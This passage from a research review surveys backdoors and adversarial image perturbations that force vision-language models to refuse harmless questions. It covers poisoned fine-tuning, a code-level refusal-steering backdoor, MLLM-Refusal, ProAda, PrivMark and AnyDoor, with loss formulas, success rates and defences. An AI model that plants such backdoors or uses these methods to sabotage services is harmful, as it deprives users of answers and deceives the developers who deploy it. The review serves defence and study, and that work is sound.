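The researchers then added a plain black image to the same kind of prompt. With the trigger, 55 of the 56 backdoors still caused refusals on 89.5% to 100% of prompts, and the other did so on 39.5%. Without the trigger, refusal rates ranged from 1.5% to 46.5%. The image therefore hardly weakened most of the backdoors, but it made some less selective.

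Asking the models to describe real photographs from the COCO dataset had a more extreme effect. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models, averaged over the four triggers.

| Model | Black image, trigger | Black image, no trigger | Photograph, trigger | Photograph, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 7.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0% | 9.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
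| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 99.9% | 3.5% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 99.9% | 28.3% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| InternVL3 14B | 100.0% | 18.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 80.6% | 5.9% | 67.9% | 0.0% |

The first three models have working backdoors that respond to the trigger and almost nothing else. Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL3 14B refuse nearly every request to describe a photograph, with or without the trigger, so their backdoors are no longer hidden and an ASR of 100% means little for them.

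The training data may be responsible. Each clean prompt was paired with a poisoned copy, so half of the answers were refusals, and none of the prompts included an image. A model that has learned to refuse half the time may default to refusing unfamiliar kinds of input. Lyu and colleagues' captioning model, also trained on half-poisoned data, had a similar problem with false triggers. A lower poisoning rate might make the text backdoor more selective, but *Under the Skin* doesn't test this.

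A text backdoor can keep working in a VLM because most VLMs put the projected image vectors and the word embeddings into a single sequence. The language model processes the trigger word as it would in a text-only prompt, except that image vectors come before it. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter which part of the sequence the trigger comes from.

They tested this by replacing about a tenth of the vectors for a black image with the trigger's embedding and leaving the trigger out of the written prompt. Averaged over the four triggers, refusals rose from 7.6% to 30.0% in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B and from 3.5% to 89.0% in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The effect was much smaller in some other models, so position and context evidently still matter.

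In Llama 3.2, the refusal rate stayed at 5.9%. Its language model reads image features through separate cross-attention layers instead of receiving them in the text sequence. The written trigger was also less reliable in Llama 3.2 when an image was present, as the table shows. These results fit the explanation, but with only one model of this type, the effect of the design can't be separated from that of the model's other features.

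A developer who builds a VLM from a language model normally trains it further, which could weaken an inherited backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) provides some evidence from robot-control models, which turn images and instructions into movements. The researchers put a backdoor that triggered a robot action, rather than a refusal, into the components of a base model that later fine-tuning changes least. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a user would. The average ASR was still 95.3% on simulated tasks and 79.8% on real ones, compared with 31.7% and 36.6% for an earlier attack that did not choose its components this way. Clean training can therefore remove much of a backdoor, but a developer can't rely on this if the attacker has prepared for further training.

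### A backdoor in the model's code

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* describes an attack in which a malicious provider publishes a VLM with altered code but unchanged weights. The provider needs no access to the developer's data or servers.

The altered code changes the activations at one of the language model's middle layers. Let a be the activation that the layer normally produces, and let g be 1 if the question contains the chosen word and 0 if it doesn't. The code replaces a with

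a′ = a + g·s

The vector s is a chosen strength multiplied by the refusal direction, which is a difference between two mean activations. The later layers run as usual on a′ instead of a.

To compute s, the researchers collected harmful requests from five public benchmarks, kept only those the model refused, and matched 32 of these with 32 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

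The researchers tested the attack on two VQA datasets by inserting the word "image" into every question. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from their list.

| Model | ASR on FineVision (20,559 questions and instructions) | ASR on TextVQA (5,730 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 100% |

LLaVA needs a stronger push than Qwen3-VL. At the lowest strength tested, Qwen3-VL refused every triggered question in FineVision, while LLaVA refused 34.6%. The provider has to adjust the strength for each model, because too strong a push disrupts LLaVA's output.

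Accuracy on clean questions was unchanged because g = 0 makes a′ equal to a, so the model performs exactly its original computation. Poisoned fine-tuning can't guarantee this, since it changes weights that the model uses for every question.

However, the guarantee covers only questions without the trigger, and "image" is very common in questions about images. A service with this backdoor would refuse to answer "What is in this image?", and its users would soon complain. The word is convenient for an experiment, but a real attacker would need one that people rarely type.

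The code added in this attack checks only the words of the question for the trigger, so no mark on a photograph can activate the backdoor. In principle, the code could check for a pattern in the image instead, but it would have to recognise that pattern under different lighting and at different sizes, which is much harder than checking for a word.

The same code works with other vectors. With a vector that represents the judgement that an image is harmless, both models described every harmful image in two test sets as harmless when the trigger was present. Computing that vector required sets of harmful and harmless images instead of text prompts.

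Fine-tuning the downloaded model doesn't remove this backdoor, because fine-tuning changes the weights, not the added code. It might shift the activations enough to make s less effective, but the code would still add s whenever the word appeared. Inspecting the learned weights wouldn't reveal the backdoor, so the developer has to audit the code to find it. Running the same weights with a trusted copy of the original code would remove the backdoor, since nothing would then add s to the activations.

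## Image perturbations that force a refusal without a backdoor

A VLM can refuse a harmless question even if nobody has tampered with its weights, training data or code. Someone with a copy of the model can compute a small change to a photograph, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the model refuse questions about the photograph. The change is barely visible to a person. It is computed for that one photograph, unlike a universal perturbation, which works on many.

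### The optimisation problem

Let δ be a list of small numbers, one to add to each colour value in the image I. Let y* be a refusal and Q a set of questions. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise the average over q in Q of p(y* | q, I + δ)

subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

The bound ε keeps the change hard to see. A common choice is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Jain and colleagues call this kind of attack targeted because it moves the output towards a chosen answer, whereas an untargeted attack only moves the output away from the correct one.

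In practice, attackers minimise the average of −log p(y* | q, I + δ). This is the same loss used in fine-tuning, but attackers use its gradient to change the pixels and keep the weights fixed.

A small change to an image can have a large effect because the image contains so many colour values. Let gⱼ be the derivative of log p(y* | q, I) with respect to colour value j. For a very small δ, the log-probability rises by about Σ gⱼδⱼ. The best δ within the bound moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the log-probability, for a total gain of about ε Σ|gⱼ|. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each contributes 0.0001, the gain is about 15, which makes the refusal more than three million times as probable. The approximation is less accurate for larger changes, so the published methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

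An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, found that random noise in the image shifted a VLM's output probabilities more than replacing words in the prompt with synonyms did. With backdoors, however, models learn a trigger word more easily than a visual trigger.

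Another experiment used image perturbations to force refusals from four VLMs. It used 161 image-question pairs from a standard benchmark, chosen because the models almost always answered them. The models refused between 88.2% and 96.9% of the questions with ε = 4/255, and between 94.4% and 100% with ε = 8/255. The attack becomes harder as the target text gets longer, so a short apology is a convenient target.

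### Why one question is not enough

These perturbations need to work for only one known question, but someone who puts a photograph online doesn't know what people will ask about it. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by attacking InstructBLIP on 32 images with 50 questions each. InstructBLIP is a VLM whose projector uses the question to select which image features to pass to the language model, so a perturbation that spoils the features for one question may leave those for another intact.

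| Questions used to compute the perturbation | Part of the model attacked | VQA score on all 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original images) | – | 78.0 |
| One known question | Final answer | 57.1 |
| All 50 questions | Final answer | 42.4 |
| 10 random questions about other images | Final answer | 57.6 |
| 10 random questions about other images | Projector output | 44.9 |

The last row is QAVA (query-agnostic visual attack), which does almost as much damage as an attack given all 50 questions, in about 5% of the time. QAVA searches for the perturbation δ that maximises the average squared difference between z(I + δ, q) and z(I, q), where z(I, q) is the projector's output for image I and question q. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for why unrelated questions work so well. Perhaps the projector extracts heavily overlapping features for different questions, so disturbing some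 of them disturbs most.

QAVA is designed to cause wrong answers rather than refusals. Its objective has no target and rewards any movement away from the original features. The model still scored 44.9 overall under the attack, largely because it scored 73.8 on yes-or-no questions. On open questions such as "What is on the table?", its score fell from 67.0 to 22.1. Forcing a refusal is harder because the features have to move to values that make the language model write an apology, whatever the question.

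### MLLM-Refusal

In *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the first method designed to make VLMs refuse harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues mention an attack published earlier that year that had already pushed models towards replies such as "don't know". Shao, Liu and colleagues imagine a company that sabotages a competitor by posting perturbed images online. People who put these images into the competitor's model get refusals and become dissatisfied, while the company's own model answers as usual.

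Their method, MLLM-Refusal, solves the problem set out above, using "shadow questions" in Q to stand in for the real ones. If the attacker knows the exact question, Q contains only that question. If he knows only the topic, a language model rephrases an example question in ten ways. If he knows neither, the language model writes fifty questions that someone might ask about any image. For each image, the researchers picked the target at random from ten apologies.

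They tested four models on 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets: VQAv2, GQA, TextVQA and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits for which they generated questions. The perturbation bound was 8/255. The table gives refusal rates averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Exact question known | Topic known | Nothing known |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89% | 93% | 93% |
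| Qwen-VL-Chat | 94% | 93% | 87% |
| InstructBLIP | 93% | 90% | 81% |
| Average | 93% | 92% | 88% |

The attack's success rate drops by only five points on average when the attacker doesn't know the question, but the shadow questions are essential. An adapted version of an older attack, which optimises the image without any question, made LLaVA refuse only 2% of the time, although the model's accuracy fell by almost half.

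GPT-4 classified the responses, with instructions to count any that contained words like "sorry" or "unfortunately" as refusals. This rule would also count an apology followed by the correct answer. Such responses must have been rare, because LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 92% to between 3% and 4%.

The perturbed image also made the models refuse questions unrelated to it, so the perturbation does more than hide the photograph's content. With general shadow questions, the models refused 86% of common-sense questions asked while the image was in their context. The effect can weaken over a long conversation. When the researchers repeated the same question over several rounds, the refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% with general shadow questions, but by less than 5% with exact or similar ones.

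Refusal rates were highest on the portraits. Shao and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models to treat faces as sensitive, so the models are already close to refusing. They didn't test this, and InstructBLIP was no easier to attack on portraits than on other images when the questions were unknown.

The refusal rate on LLaVA peaked at a perturbation bound of 8/255 and declined at larger bounds. Too many optimisation steps also lowered it. The researchers attribute both effects to the perturbation overfitting to the wording of the shadow questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose method optimises for a single prompt, saw no general decline between 8/255 and 16/255.

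### Transfer to other models

MLLM-Refusal has almost no effect on models that the attacker left out of the optimisation. The highest refusal rate that Shao and colleagues highlight is 8%, for Qwen-VL-Chat with images perturbed against LLaVA. This suits the imagined company, because its own model must keep working. The company can also target several competitors' models at once by averaging the loss over them. With three targets, the refusal rates were 90%, 80% and 80%, while InstructBLIP, which was not targeted, never refused. This test used only ten image-question pairs, so InstructBLIP's true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%.

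MLLM-Refusal attributes the lack of transfer to the models' different projectors. That can't be the full explanation, because other perturbations do transfer between the same models. QAVA images computed on InstructBLIP reduced MiniGPT-4's captioning score from 89.7 to between 12.9 and 18.0. The two models have the same type of vision encoder, which probably helps, but MLLM-Refusal had that advantage too. The attacks' different targets are a more likely explanation. A perturbation that scrambles one model's image features will often scramble another's, but features that lead one language model to write "I'm sorry" may have a different effect on another, or none.

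### Noise, purification and adversarial training

Shao and colleagues tested three countermeasures on LLaVA with images from VQAv2. For each, they measured the refusal rate on perturbed images and the accuracy on clean ones.

| Countermeasure | Refusal rate on perturbed images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 90% | 92% |
| Gaussian noise | Almost 0% | About 80% |
| Diffusion-based purification, one step | Below 20% | 82% |
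| Diffusion-based purification, two steps | Almost 0% | 78% |
| Adversarial training | About 60% | Much lower than before |

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every colour value. The perturbation is a precise combination of many small changes, so random changes of similar size disrupt it. DiffPure, a purification method, also adds noise but then uses an image-generating model to remove it and, ideally, the perturbation too. One step of purification made the VLM's responses take 8% longer, and two steps 13% longer.

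Both methods stop most of the refusals, but the operator doesn't know which images are perturbed and has to treat them all, which lowers accuracy by 10 to 14 points for every user. Unless perturbed images are common, this loss does more harm than the attack. Applying the noise only to images that the model had just refused would avoid most of the loss, though Shao and colleagues did not try this.

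Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on perturbed images so that it learns to answer questions about them. The researchers used only 50 such examples for training and another 50 for testing. The poor result shows that training on so few examples fails, but it is weak evidence about what a developer could achieve with thousands.

### Refusals that protect photographs

*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind MLLM-Refusal, presents the same effect as a privacy tool called ImageProtector. People perturb their photos before posting them, so that anyone who runs a VLM over thousands of profiles to find names or locations gets refusals instead. The optimisation is the same, and the tests add two newer models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers note that any other text could replace the refusal, but they chose refusals because they fit almost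 any question and resemble what the models already write for safety reasons.

Weak transfer between models, which helps a saboteur, is a serious limitation here because the owner has to guess which models other people will use and needs full access to each of them. The researchers focus on open-weight models, which give the owner that access and are much cheaper than commercial services for analysing images in bulk. Computation is another obstacle, since MLLM-Refusal needed about 46 minutes on a GPU per image when the questions were unknown.

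ImageProtector is also meant to block every question, including ones the owner would welcome. A blind user could no longer get a VLM to describe a friend's protected holiday photograph.

### Refusing only some questions

*Answer It or Not?* addresses this problem. In that paper, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) compute perturbations, called ProAda, that block questions about private matters and leave other answers as they were. If T is the target answer and f(I, q) the model's original answer, the objective amounts to minimising

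average over private questions of −log p(T | q, I + δ) + w · average over ordinary questions of −log p(f(I, q) | q, I + δ)

with the same kind of bound on δ. The weight w sets the balance between the two parts, which the method optimises in alternating steps. A fixed change to the pixels can treat two questions differently because the model processes the image and the question together. The ordinary questions stop the perturbation from blocking everything, much as negative examples stop a two-part backdoor from responding to one part alone.

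ProAda also shifts the internal representation of each private question to make the target answer less likely, so the perturbation has to work for a wider range of wordings. A simple classifier rejects any shift that makes the question no longer look private.

The main tests used BLIP-2 and 200 images containing 24 kinds of private content, such as passports, faces and medicines. The target answer was "Unknown", which is close to a refusal but doesn't decline to answer. CroPA and Multi-P in the table are older methods that don't account for what a question is about.

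| Method | Private questions answered "Unknown" | Ordinary questions with the answer preserved |
|---|---|---|
| CroPA, optimised on all questions | 93.8% | 43.1% |
| CroPA, optimised on private questions | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| Multi-P, optimised on all questions | 88.5% | 77.8% |
| Multi-P, optimised on private questions | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| ProAda | 93.0% | 92.4% |

ProAda's advantage is almost entirely in the last column. The older methods don't block every question either, since even the least selective one preserved 43.1% of the ordinary answers. An answer counts as preserved if it closely resembles the original, whether or not the original was correct.

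The optimisation used 20% of the private questions and 5% of the ordinary ones, and the results also hold for the rest. Even if ProAda had succeeded on every private question used in the optimisation, its success rate on the others would still be about 91%.

It is less certain that the two lists of questions represent privacy well. "How many people's faces are visible in this image?" is on the private list, but "How many people are captured in the image?" is on the ordinary one. The ordinary list also includes a question about the socioeconomic context that the image implies, which many people would consider intrusive. Most ordinary questions are about objects such as bridges or umbrellas. A simple classifier can tell the two lists apart almost perfectly, but real questions would be harder to separate.

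ProAda did even better with "I am sorry" as the target, blocking 98.5% of private questions and preserving 97.3% of ordinary answers. The target "0" worked equally well (99.0% and 98.7%), so this result doesn't show that refusals are unusually easy to force. "Metaphor" blocked only 35.5%. The tests also can't show whether training a model to refuse requests makes a forced refusal easier, because the language model in BLIP-2 here, OPT-2.7B, is not a chat model with such training.

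On LLaVA-1.5, ProAda blocked 98.3% of private questions but preserved only 77.6% of ordinary answers. Transfer was again weak, as images computed on BLIP-2 changed 53.8% of InstructBLIP's answers to private questions but turned only 9.6% of the answers into "Unknown". On BLIP-2, rotating the image cut the share of blocked questions from 93.0% to 62.0% and the share of preserved answers to 79.6%.

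*Who Can See Through You?* (2025) proposed a method that makes replies such as "Don't know" more likely for private questions and less likely for all others. Bai and colleagues proposed the same two-sided aim ten months later, but they describe their work as the first on perturbations that adapt to the question.

A newer method works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, compute a refusal direction s, as the difference between a model's mean activations for refusals and for direct answers to questions about a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. They then look for a δ that maximises

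cos(a(I + δ, q) − a(I, q), s)

where a is the activation at the last token before the model begins its answer. The cosine is 1 when the perturbation moves the activation exactly along s. The architectural backdoor added a refusal direction through altered code, whereas PrivMark obtains a similar shift from the pixels alone. A second direction, almost at right angles to the first, makes the model leave personal details out of general descriptions.

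Xing and colleagues compared their method with ImageProtector. The first three columns of numbers give refusal rates for direct questions about personal attributes, and the last three give accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Model | Refusals, original image | Refusals, ImageProtector | Refusals, PrivMark | Accuracy, original image | Accuracy, ImageProtector | Accuracy, PrivMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
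| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.0% | 96.6% | 56.7% | 63.1% | 31.4% | 51.9% |
| InternVL3 | 53.7% | 64.0% | 85.7% | 60.6% | 45.0% | 54.4% |

ImageProtector forces more refusals than PrivMark on two of the three models but reduces accuracy far more on all three. Its 64.0% refusal rate on InternVL3 is only about ten percentage points above the rate for unprotected images, because that model already refuses most personal questions. PrivMark is more selective, but on Qwen2.5-VL it fails to force a refusal on more than four in ten of them.

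PrivMark images also worked to some extent on seven models not used in the optimisation, including commercial ones, reducing the disclosure of personal attributes by 2.3 to 36.6 percentage points more than random noise of the same size did. Xing and colleagues found that refusal directions computed separately in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have a cosine similarity above 0.7 at every layer, which may explain why the effect transfers. However, the transfer figures measure disclosure, and a model can disclose less without refusing.

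## How backdoors and adversarial perturbations differ, and the cases in between

A forced refusal looks the same to the user whether a backdoor or an adversarial perturbation caused it. The developer needs to know which, because replacing the model's weights and code with clean ones would stop only the backdoor.

*Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2020) gives the usual contrast between adversarial attacks, which need a separate change for each input, and backdoor attacks, which use one fixed trigger on an altered model. These differences don't always occur together.

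| Criterion | Backdoor | Perturbation for one image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The model's weights or code, and usually the input | Only the input | Only the input |
| When he prepares the attack | Before the user runs the model | Once the model exists | Once the model exists |
| Whether the same pattern works on unseen images | Yes | Rarely | Often |
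| Whether each new image needs fresh optimisation | No | Yes | No |
| What an untouched copy of the model does with the same input | Answers normally | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the first and last criteria separate backdoors from both kinds of perturbation. The first defines a backdoor, and a developer can observe the last, which follows from that definition.

Timing is a less reliable way to tell the two apart. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and attacks with altered inputs in the deployment stage, but a malicious provider can add a backdoor to a model's code after training. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also demonstrates backdoors that respond to features some inputs already contain, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any input. NIST is therefore too strict when it describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both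 training and test data.

A pattern that looks optimised could be either an adversarial perturbation or a backdoor trigger. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), an attacker can choose any trigger for a backdoor, while a universal adversarial patch depends on the model. But dual-key backdoors use optimised patches as triggers, and these patches work only because the attacker has also altered the VQA model.

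### One formula for both attacks

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, describe the two attacks on image classifiers as special cases of one problem. Adapted to a refusal y*, with model weights θ and a change r that all images share, the attacker solves

minimise over θ and r the average of −log p_θ(y* | q, I + r)

subject to two limits. The change r can be no larger than ε, and the model's outputs on other inputs can shift by no more than d on average. If the attacker may change both the weights and the images, the result is a backdoor. If he must leave the weights alone, it is a universal perturbation, or an ordinary one if he has only a single image to attack. If ε = 0, he alters only the model, which then misbehaves on certain unaltered images.

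Larger changes to the image make an attack easier to see, and larger changes to the model are more likely to cause side effects on other inputs. Pang and colleagues found that the two kinds of change reinforce each other, so an attacker who uses both can make the trigger smaller or more transparent. Attacks therefore range continuously from a pure perturbation to a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger.

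The limit d applies to the model's behaviour, so a model that someone has altered can still satisfy it. For example, the architectural backdoor described earlier satisfies d = 0 because it changes no answer to a clean question, even though the attacker has rewritten part of the code.

### The two-by-two test

Suppose a developer has a suspect model and a clean copy that differs only in whatever the attacker may have changed. She tests both models on 1,000 harmless image-question pairs, with and without the suspicious mark. The refusal counts below are invented.

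| | Clean images | Marked images, if the cause is a backdoor | Marked images, if the cause is a perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3 | 6 | 951 |
| Suspect model | 4 | 968 | 947 |

With a backdoor, only the combination of suspect model and marked image produces many refusals. With a perturbation, the mark produces them in both models. A subtraction summarises the difference:

(suspect, marked − suspect, clean) − (clean model, marked − clean model, clean)

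The result is 964 − 3 = 961 for the backdoor and 943 − 948 = −5 for the perturbation.

The clean images are also needed, to check whether the mark causes the refusals. If the suspect model refused 412 clean pairs and 415 marked ones, it would be overcautious with or without the mark.

The clean model's six refusals of marked images don't indicate a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports a similar check, in which clean classifiers sometimes chose the attacker's target class when given inputs with a backdoor's trigger. The researchers attribute this to the natural rate at which altered inputs end up in that class. The natural rate of refusals could be high if the mark covers what the question is about. For example, a clean model may well decline to count pizza slices that it can't see.

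The marked inputs must contain the whole trigger. If a backdoor requires a patch and a word, both models will answer normally when given images with only the patch.

### What a defender may lack

The test requires marked inputs, and many defenders have none. In the *DeBackdoor* (2025) scenario, a developer has a model and a small set of clean samples, but no access to the model's internals and no examples of clean or backdoored models to compare. She can fill in only one of the four cells. The operator of a running service is better off, because the logs may contain images that the model refused.

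A clean copy may be even harder to find. *Lie Detector* (2025) proposes comparing two models from outside suppliers and notes that one, both or neither may have a backdoor. If both had the same backdoor, perhaps inherited from the same teacher, both would refuse images containing the trigger, and the developer would wrongly conclude that an adversarial perturbation caused the refusals.

A developer is likely to mistake an adversarial perturbation for a backdoor if the clean model is only similar to the suspect one. Shao and colleagues found that their refusal perturbations had almost no effect on models left out of the optimisation. If the developer used such a model as the clean copy, only the suspect model would refuse, just as it would if it had a backdoor.

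An adversarial image optimised on one model can fail even on a closely related one. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimised images to make VLMs comply with harmful requests, and tested more than 40 models. On the attacked model, the images raised a score for harmful and helpful answers to about 87.5%. On three models with the same starting weights but some additional training data, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The images had no effect on a model that started from the same weights but went through two training stages instead of one. The study tested jailbreaks, not forced refusals, but its results show how quickly further training can make a perturbation fail.

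The most obvious clean copy of a fine-tuned VLM is the public model it came from, but a perturbation computed on the fine-tuned model may not work on that base model. In the other direction, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that ordinary optimised images rarely transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned versions. Its own attack, which simulates the effects of fine-tuning and adds steering text, succeeded in more than 86.5% of attempts on fine-tuned Qwen2-VL models. Other methods have also improved transfer since 2024. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes earlier failures to a loss that made images overfit the model used to compute them, and reports much better transfer with a smoother loss.

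If the suspect model and a clean copy both refuse to answer, that is good evidence of an adversarial perturbation, unless the two models could share a backdoor. If the suspect model alone refuses, that is good evidence of a backdoor only when the clean copy is nearly exact. An exact copy is easiest to get when the developer suspects the code, because they can run the same weights with trusted code.

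If she has no close copy but has the original of a marked photograph, she can subtract the original from the marked version and add the difference to new photographs. A perturbation computed for one image should mostly stop working on the new ones. A backdoor trigger should keep working, but a universal perturbation might too.

### Universal perturbations

An attacker can also search for one perturbation δ that forces refusals on many images at once. If the search succeeds, the attacker can add δ to other images, just as they would add a trigger.

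*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* calls a universal adversarial patch a "ghost" backdoor, because its effect is similar to a backdoor's but it exploits a property that the clean model already has. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* concludes that a backdoor with a pixel pattern as its trigger achieves nothing more than a universal perturbation, even though the attacker has to change the model to create the backdoor. Either one can make a classifier assign any image to a class of the attacker's choice.

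The same paper also gives reasons to prefer a backdoor. The trigger can be much smaller, and the researchers got a single-pixel trigger to work in an ImageNet classifier. A backdoor can also make the model perform a different task, whereas an earlier perturbation that did this covered almost 90% of the image. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* adds that triggers usually succeed more often than perturbations, especially when the attacker wants a particular output.

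"Universal" has several meanings in this literature. *CUBA* (2025) describes the errors that universal perturbations cause as inherently unpredictable. That fits the original kind, which has no chosen target, but not the targeted kind that a forced refusal requires. For VLMs, "universal" can also mean that a perturbation works across many questions rather than many images. Bai and colleagues distinguish perturbations that work across prompts from those that work across models. Each of Schaeffer and colleagues' images was universal in that it worked with many prompts, but the attacker had to submit that particular image.

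Some newer perturbations are universal across images and transfer to other models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses a single perturbation to steer unseen images towards a chosen target in commercial models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. It raised the success rate by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0 over the strongest earlier universal method.

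Normally trained models may also respond to patterns that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls these natural backdoors and includes among them patches and distortions too visible or complex to count as universal perturbations. Strictly, they are not backdoors, and an untouched copy of the model in the two-by-two test would also respond to them.

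A universal perturbation can also exploit a real backdoor. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) found in *Universal Soldier* that misleading a backdoored classifier takes a smaller universal perturbation than misleading a clean one, because the optimisation tends to find the shortcut that the trigger uses. Someone who knows nothing about the backdoor could activate it this way. The two-by-two test would then correctly indicate a backdoor, even though the pattern came from an adversarial search.

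### AnyDoor

AnyDoor is harder to classify. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, add one universal perturbation to every image, and the model answers normally until a certain word appears in the question. Let A add the perturbation to an image and B add the word to a question. For an unaltered model f, the attack should satisfy two conditions:

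f(A(I), q) = f(I, q)

f(A(I), B(q)) = the target answer

A dual-key backdoor also satisfies both conditions. The backdoored model must also answer normally when the image contains no pattern, with or without the word. AnyDoor meets this requirement almost automatically, because it leaves the model unaltered and the word has no special effect by itself.

The attacker finds the perturbation by minimising a loss over K image-question pairs:

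(1/K) Σₖ [ −w₁ log p(y* | B(qₖ), A(Iₖ)) − w₂ log p(f(Iₖ, qₖ) | qₖ, A(Iₖ)) ]

The first term rewards the target answer y* when the trigger word is present. The second rewards the model's own original answer when the word is absent, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct answers. Lu and colleagues weighted the two terms equally in their main tests. Bai and colleagues' privacy perturbations have a similar two-part objective, but each perturbation is made for one image, and its effect depends on the question's topic rather than a trigger word.

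Lu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with the trigger "SUDO" and a target sentence about wanting to destroy the world. They evaluated the attack on 200 samples not used in the optimisation. When they optimised a narrow border of noise around VQAv2 images using 40 samples, the output matched the target exactly in 89.5% of cases. The rate was 88.5% with 80 samples, 98.5% with 160 and 96.5% with 200. A perturbation spread over the whole image was less effective, at 52.5% with 40 samples, even though its bound of 32/255 was four times the one Shao and colleagues used.

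The first condition held only approximately. With the border but no trigger word, the answers scored 45.1 out of 100 on BLEU@4, which measures overlap in short word sequences with the original answers, and 73.1 on ROUGE-L, a more lenient measure. A correct answer in different words loses points on both measures, so the scores don't show how many answers became wrong. Lu and colleagues show one case where the model wrote the target without the trigger word and one where the trigger word was present but the model didn't write the target. They don't report a false-trigger rate.

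Gaussian noise weakened the attack but did not stop it:

| Dataset | Exact matches, no noise | Exact matches, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 89.5% | 74.0% |
| SVIT | 95.0% | 85.5% |
| DALLE-3 (generated images) | 95.5% | 45.5% |

Cropping and resizing had little effect on the border. Noise stopped nearly all of Shao and colleagues' forced refusals, so the border seems more robust than their attack. One likely reason is that the border's pixels can take any value, but the two studies may also have used different amounts of noise.

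None of the targets that Lu and colleagues list is a refusal. Most are offensive sentences or pieces of code. One of these, a command to delete an account, was the output in 46.5% of cases on VQAv2 and never on the other two datasets. For InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, which usually answer in a few words, they chose a short "error code". An error code also leaves the user without an answer, but it doesn't decline the question. An apology could be used as the target in the same loss, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that apologies are not especially hard to force, but AnyDoor hasn't been tested with one.

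### Is "test-time backdoor" a good name?

Lu and colleagues chose the name AnyDoor because the attacker prepares the attack first and activates it later, as with a backdoor. An ordinary adversarial image takes effect as soon as someone submits it, but a model can process an AnyDoor image many times without visible effect until a question contains the trigger word.

They also argue that this division suits the two kinds of input, because an image has many pixels to adjust and is therefore better for preparing a complicated effect, while a word is easy to type at the right moment. They imagine an attacker who puts a sticker on a robot's camera, so that every photograph carries the perturbation, and later gives the robot an instruction containing the trigger word. They describe these demonstrations as mainly conceptual.

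The objection is that nobody has altered the model. An untouched copy would respond to the same images and questions in the same way, inspecting the weights would reveal nothing, and removing the border would end the attack. The attacker can also change the trigger word or the target by computing a new border, whereas changing a planted backdoor would normally require altering the model again.

Others have nevertheless adopted the name to some extent. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) includes AnyDoor in its table of backdoor attacks and lists its phase as "inference". It also labels the attack black-box, although computing the perturbation requires gradients from the model.

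The objection is stronger, because the name "backdoor" suggests an altered model and so leads defenders to look in the wrong place. "Question-triggered universal perturbation" would be clumsier but more accurate. Still, in the camera example, a person who tested the whole robot would find hidden behaviour that a secret word activates, and might reasonably say that the robot had a backdoor even though its model did not. If the attacker added the border by altering the code that prepares images for the model, the attack would be a backdoor in the ordinary sense.

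### Disrupting an answer and choosing one

Making a model answer badly is much easier than making it give a chosen answer, as universal perturbations show. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a perturbation that attacks only the vision encoder. This perturbation reduced LLaVA-1.5's score on VQAv2 from 80.0 to 0.3, while three older methods left it between 69.6 and 74.7. A model that refused every question would also score close to zero, so the score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

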